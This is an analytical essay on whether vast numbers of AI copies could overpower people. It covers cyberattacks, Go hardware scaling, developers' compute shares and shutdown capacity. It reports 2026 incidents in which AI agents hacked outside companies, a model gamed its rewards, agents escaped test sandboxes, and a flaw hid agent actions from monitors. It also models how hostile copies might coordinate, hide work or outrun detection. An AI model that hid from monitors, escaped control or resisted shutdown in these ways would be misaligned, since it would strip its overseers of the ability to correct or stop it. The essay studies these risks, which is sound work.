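Defenders must fix flaws as well as find them. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that the bottleneck is moving to checking reports, writing fixes and releasing them. Mozilla credited Mythos with finding 271 bugs for one new version of its Firefox browser, and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 alone. Other organisations may have a longer backlog of unfixed flaws. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Firms were as quick as before to fix the flaws that outsiders reported,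 but that doesn't show how many other flaws were waiting.

In the software model, *D* should therefore be the number of flaws the defender has fixed, not the number it has found. If each side finds eight of ten flaws and the defender fixes all eight, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. If the defender can fix only three, the attacker has 5.6. If both sides then added copies to look for flaws, the attacker would benefit, because it can use a flaw without waiting for anyone to approve and install a fix.

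Attackers are getting better tools too. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed a simulated break-in to a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. The best American models succeeded in six or seven. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that cheap automated attackers will go after unusual and custom-built systems that human attackers never thought worth the effort. A small hospital's booking software, for example, may have dozens of flaws and nobody looking for them. Such software is at the low end of the scale, where growth helps the attacker, even if Apple and Google are approaching the high end.

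But defenders' effort can also spread. Mosk found that outside researchers who had specialised in the software of the firms with Mythos reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other companies' products. And an attacker who knows of many flaws may not be much better off. Pesoli and colleagues point out that stolen passwords and deceptive emails are often cheaper ways into a network than a new flaw. In 20 percent of the breaches in one industry report they cite, attackers got in by exploiting flaws, and in 22 percent they misused login details.

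### More hardware in the game of Go

Board games give a cleaner test because the rules are fixed and researchers know how much hardware each side uses. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, plays Go by looking ahead. Its neural networks select promising moves and evaluate the positions that follow. More hardware lets the program examine more positions in the same time.

DeepMind ran the same program on one machine with eight graphics chips and on a network of machines with 176. The larger version won 77 percent of the games between them. In the contest formula, that win rate with 22 times the chips corresponds to an *m* of about 0.4. If *m* stayed at 0.4, a player would need roughly 100,000 times its opponent's hardware to win 99 percent of games.

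But *m* was much lower when the system already had many chips. A version with two chips won 95 percent of games against a version with one, which corresponds to an *m* above 4. A version with 280 chips won only 53 percent against the version with 176, and that small lead could easily be chance.

A better program then beat one that used more chips. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself and ran on four of Google's specialised chips. The version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 used 48, and AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against it.

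The match shows how poorly extra hardware made up for weaker judgement, but because the two programs were not equally skilled, it does not show how numbers affect a contest between equals. AlphaGo Zero's network reached a rating of 3,055 when it played its first choice without looking ahead. An earlier AlphaGo that looked ahead with 176 chips had 3,144, only slightly higher on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit the better algorithm for most of the gain. Silver and colleagues also found that two changes to the network's design were worth about 600 points each. In DeepMind's earlier tests, under different conditions, going from eight chips to 280 had added 278 points.

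Numbers did help produce the better player. In its first three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, about 1,500 games must have been running at any moment. All these games trained one set of weights, which could then win on a single machine. So a large population of copies may be most useful before a contest, for finding ways to train a system that needs far fewer copies.

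### What extra copies buy

What a side gains from more copies depends mainly on what limits the outcome.

| What limits the outcome | Example | What extra copies buy |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding a flaw before someone fixes it | A better chance of being first, until there is nothing left to find |
| Speed | Finishing a new weapon before a rival | Less time on work that divides, but no less on steps that have to wait |
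| Quality of the best move | A game of Go | A slightly better move, or the same one |
| Physical force | Holding a city | Better planning and a pilot for every machine, but no machines |
| Human consent | Winning an election | A conversation with every voter, but no votes |
| A fixed prize | Profiting from wrongly priced shares | A larger share of the same total |

Numbers come closest to deciding the outcome in a search. But a race that looks like a search may be limited by how fast each copy works. If a weapon takes one copy 100 hours to design and a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, a hundred copies finish less than an hour after a million would. If the hundred start an hour earlier, they finish first, although the other side has 10,000 times as many copies.

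In a physical fight, Lanchester's *x* is the number of weapons or soldiers, which may have little to do with the number of copies. A million copies with 1,000 armed drones have the strength of 1,000 drones. Extra copies can fly the drones better, design new ones or run the factories that build them, but those factories need materials, power and time. Biological weapons may be an exception, because a small amount of material could do enormous harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage with biological weapons and that AI could increase it.

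Where power depends on human consent, as in an election, a court or an army, copies can reach everyone whose consent matters. A million copies, each holding 50 ten-minute conversations in a row, could speak to 50 million voters in a little over eight hours. Once everyone has heard from one copy, extra copies can only talk to the same people again. Ten copies making the same argument are unlikely to be ten times as persuasive as one, and they may annoy the voter.

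With a fixed prize, the return to each new copy falls quickly. Suppose two trading firms compete for $100 million in profits, and each firm's share follows the contest formula with an *m* of 1. If both have 1,000 copies, they get $50 million each. If one firm adds 9,000 copies, its share rises to about $91 million. Adding another 90,000 brings in only about $8 million more, which may not pay for the chips. Karnofsky expects copies to make money in financial markets, but these falling returns limit how much they can make there, since a mispriced stock stops being profitable once enough copies trade on it.

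A serious attempt to take power would probably involve several of these contests. If the copies have to win all of them, the contest in which numbers help least limits their overall chance of success. Suppose they have a 99 percent chance of breaking into the computers they need, a 99 percent chance of earning enough money, and a 30 percent chance of persuading the people who guard the power stations and data centres. If the three are independent, the plan has about a 29 percent chance of working. Raising the first two chances to 100 percent would increase that only to 30 percent.

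The copies are much better off if any one of several plans would be enough, because a large population can pursue them all at once. Five independent plans, each with a 30 percent chance of success, give an 83 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But plans that all depend on the same guards are not independent, because guards who refuse to cooperate with one plan will probably refuse the others too.

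## Opponents' copies and control of the machines

The sixth premise of the argument from numbers is that opponents can neither match the copies nor shut them down. Both parts depend on who controls the machines, because opponents can run copies of their own and every copy runs on hardware that somebody can switch off.

### Who runs the copies

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading AI developers used at the end of 2025. The table compares the central estimates with the world's working stock of AI chips, which was 16 million or 12 million H100-equivalents, depending on the assumed installation time.

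| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% | 51% |

OpenAI's share agrees with the 10 to 15 percent that Epoch AI estimated in May. Google DeepMind may have had more, since its 90 percent interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The figures leave out the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add 5 percent of the world total. Even with those chips, no developer had close to a majority. The remaining chips ran smaller companies' models, open models, image generators and the systems that choose what people see on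 social media.

Suppose one developer runs 10 million copies and everyone else runs 80 million, all equally good. If their efforts follow the contest formula with an *m* of 1, the developer has an 11 percent chance of winning a contest against all the others. If its copies multiply tenfold while theirs do too, it has 100 million against 800 million, and its chance is still 11 percent. If only its own copies had multiplied, the chance would have risen to 56 percent. (Growth on both sides can still favour attack or defence, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models.)

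Growth that leaves developers' relative positions unchanged can still shift the balance between AI systems and people. The 90 million copies equalled 1.8 percent of the world's working-age population, and the 900 million equal 18 percent.

The rivals' copies also have to be good enough. AISI estimates that open models trail the best private ones by four to eight months, which is roughly how far behind a rival without its own leading model would be. The cost of running a system of fixed ability falls by a factor of 3.2 to 10 each year. If an open model costs as much to run as the leader's equivalent did four months earlier, the rival needs 1.5 to 2.2 times as much hardware as the leader to do the same work. A rival with twice as many chips could roughly make up for that, but extra chips don't help with work that only the newest model can do.

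### If AI systems on every side join together

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky says he doesn't think a balance of power would help prevent an AI takeover if the AI systems on all sides have goals that differ from people's and are willing to work together. The rivals' copies would then add to the number of AI systems working against people. Many people respond to stories of AI takeover by arguing that if lots of companies and governments have AI, none of them can use it to defeat the rest. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable answer to many horror stories about new military technology.

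This reply is correct as far as it goes, but it makes the argument depend much more on coordination than on numbers. Let *N* now be the number of copies in the whole world, *f* the fraction that join the attack, and *g* the fraction that people successfully use to defend themselves. If each copy does one person's work and the larger side wins, the attackers win when

*N* × (*f* − *g*) > *H*

where *H* is the number of people on the other side. If every copy joins, the attackers need more copies than there are people. If 60 percent join and 40 percent defend, they need five times as many. With a working-age population of 5 billion, that is 25 billion copies. If as many defend as attack, no number of copies is enough, because each new batch strengthens both sides equally.

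The Hugging Face agents all came from one company, so their cooperation is weak evidence that *f* would be large among rival companies' models.

Karnofsky has a better reply about *g*. Once an attack was under way, people could shut down the copies they noticed taking part, but he thinks they might struggle to get useful work from the rest. If people couldn't tell which of the rest were loyal, the safe choice would be to switch them all off. Those copies would then help neither side, and *g* would fall to zero. With 60 percent attacking and no copies defending, the attackers would need about 8 billion copies instead of 25 billion.

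Defenders are becoming more dependent on *g*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models. If a company guards its copies with more copies of the same model, whatever turned the first group hostile may also have affected the second. The company could use another company's model instead, but that model would need to be good enough to notice what the copies were doing.

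### If one developer gets far ahead

The balance of power can also fail without any agreement between rival models. Chan and colleagues point out that states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none can vastly outthink and outperform the rest. To match everyone else combined, a developer with 11 percent of the world's computing power would have to get about eight times as much work from each chip as the others do.

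A four-month lead could become worth much more than it is today. Chan and colleagues calculate a 17-month research loop in which the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months. At that pace, a developer four months ahead gets almost twice as much work from each chip. Near the end of the loop, each doubling takes only a few weeks, so efficiency doubles about four and a half times in four months. The same lead then gives the developer about 23 times as much work from each chip, enough for 11 percent of the chips to do more than the other 89 percent.

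This calculation assumes that all the progress goes into running copies more cheaply, and that rivals stay exactly four months behind. But a leader that kept its best models secret might extend its lead. A rival that stole the leader's weights could close most of the gap at once, since it would already have the chips.

The leader's copies would not need help from anyone else's models, but the people in charge of those copies might be the first danger. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. Automating government work could also mean that fewer people would need to cooperate for someone to seize power. Rivals who saw this coming might attack first, or threaten to. But the technology might spread quickly enough to preserve the balance of power, and advances that mainly help defenders could make the world more stable.

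### Who can switch the copies off

An operator can stop copies in several ways, the mildest of which is to withdraw access so that customers or staff can no longer send the model work. The operator can also end the running copies, cut their connections to other computers, or lock away the weights so that nobody can start new copies. Cutting the power stops everything on a machine, including work unrelated to the model.

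The company that runs a model often doesn't own the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Copies that had deceived or taken over their operator would therefore still be running on hardware that another company could turn off.

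Governments can also order a shutdown. On 12 June 2026, the United States told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for every customer to make sure that it complied. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that they were back after 19 days.

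### The pauses of 2026

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case which work could restart. In August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Anthropic paused some training that month, after its models broke into outside organisations' computers during tests.

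OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Late that month, it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models.

| Announced in 2026 | What stopped or waited | How long |
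|---|---|---|
| June | Customers' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days |
| August | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models meant for release | 2 weeks |
| August | Higher-risk training environments for Anthropic's unreleased models | Several weeks |
| September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models | 11 days |
| November | The start of training for Anthropic's next model | At least 6 weeks |

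The September figure comes from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and the November one from Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Operators can also undo some of what a model has learned. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun to game its rewards. The company went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training before continuing (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

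These cases show that companies can stop a great deal of activity, even when doing so has drawbacks. But as far as the companies have reported, no model contested the decision. A system trying to keep running could have prepared for a pause by moving its work elsewhere or hiding it. Even without resistance, OpenAI took six days longer to shut down one version of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack than to shut down the rest.

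OpenAI's tests suggest that a contested shutdown would be harder. During the September pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws and found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. But earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed that flaw too, though the two groups have not checked the fix.

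The pauses were also partial. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customers' products continued during OpenAI's August pause, and the June order left Anthropic's other models available. Nobody has yet tried to switch off most AI systems at once.

### What makes a shutdown costly

A company that turns off its models loses money at once. Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, turning off all its models for 19 days would cost it about $1.6 billion, and its customers might lose more. In June, customers could switch to an older model or another company's. If all AI systems were shut down, they would have no substitute, and those that had replaced more of their staff with AI would take longer to recover.

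Competition makes the decision to pause harder. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes companies that want to look careful without slowing down so much that customers leave for a more capable rival. After OpenAI's August pause, there was no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would allow themselves enough time before moving on, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026). Yet OpenAI paused again a month later, and Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to have to do so in future. Repeated pauses give a company practice and may make the next one easier to order.

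The machines are also spread among many owners. If the five big cloud companies cut the power to all their AI chips, the remaining 29 percent would be about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, as of the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's token method, those could support nearly 70 million worker-equivalents. Some are in countries that might refuse to join the shutdown, and copies running without an operator's permission could be on machines whose owners don't know the copies are there. Still, a population that lost 71 percent of its hardware at once would be far weaker, and the defenders could then concentrate on the rest.

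Detection can be the slowest step. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the staff can't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. In that hour, a copy running at 230 tokens a second produces about 830,000 tokens, which is a day's work by the low end of Epoch AI's estimate from software tasks. A thousand copies could do a thousand days' work before anyone stopped them. Anthropic uses a faster system in some of its tests. It blocks a suspicious action before it happens and ends the task.

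Monitoring also takes up hardware. OpenAI estimates that its monitors use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work they watch. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips can run about a sixth fewer copies.

Activity that the monitors miss can go unnoticed for much longer. Before the summer, Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of its evaluation records, and only after the runs had finished. It found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 past runs. Google reported in September, only after a newspaper asked, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May. Google may have noticed the hacks before it reported them.

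Karnofsky accepts that the power to unplug servers would hinder hostile AI systems, but this does not reassure him much. He expects a large population of them to hide its activity, for instance by making a company's servers appear to be doing profitable work. If the population had its own property and enough weapons and human allies, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. The flaw that METR and Redwood Research found shows that hiding work from monitors is possible in principle, though hiding a whole server farm would be much harder than hiding hundreds of actions.

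An operator can test in advance whether it could stop its agents. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and checks that they have lost access to its systems and are doing nothing. The article argues that organisations should test agents as a team, since tests of single agents can miss what they do together. Drills would reveal broken controls, but an agent waiting for a better opportunity to resist might pass every one.

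### Putting hundreds of millions of workers to use

Karnofsky's population of copies could grow through trade only if somebody found it useful work, and no employer has ever taken on several hundred million workers in a year. A manager given a million new staff would have to decide what each should do, who should check the results, and in what order to combine the parts. Much of their output would then have to wait for factories, clinical trials, regulators and buyers. For example, the copies might design a thousand promising drugs in a month but earn nothing from them for a decade.

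Current agents also need a lot of human help. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If 300 million copies each did one such task a day and half of them needed five minutes of help, that help would take 12.5 million hours a day, or the full working time of about 1.6 million people.

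Some of these obstacles would shrink. Agents' success rates at OpenAI generally rose between January and July 2026, and more capable copies could supervise the others. Companies will also have years to adapt if AI systems improve gradually. Some work needs little organising, such as searching millions of programs for flaws, and the company that made the copies may be able to use many of them for its own AI research. Copies carrying out an attack also wouldn't have to wait for regulators or customers.

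The objection is therefore strongest against the part of Karnofsky's argument in which copies quickly earn enough to buy hardware for billions more. It matters less if a few million copies would be enough to take control. Slow absorption also makes shutdown easier, because a society that has found little use for its AI systems would lose little by turning them off.

### Access and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world outside the machine. They argue that this power depends on what people and institutions allow the system to control. A million highly capable copies would have very little power if they had no bank account, weapons or authority over anyone. Organisations usually adopt new technology slowly, can limit what each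 system has access to, and have reason to demand a good record on minor tasks before trusting a system with important ones.

The June order is good evidence for this view. A single government letter cut off all customers' access to two of the most capable models in the world on the same day, regardless of how many copies were running. It worked because Anthropic obeyed and still controlled its models.

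But institutions don't always control access as well as they intend. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials they had found on the internet. Condon reports that OpenAI agents also found keys for retrieving data from the US Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. In both cases, people had left credentials where agents could find them, and large numbers of copies are well suited to searching for them.

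Institutions can also hand over access deliberately, because AI systems are useful and rivals are using them. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help build its successors, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.
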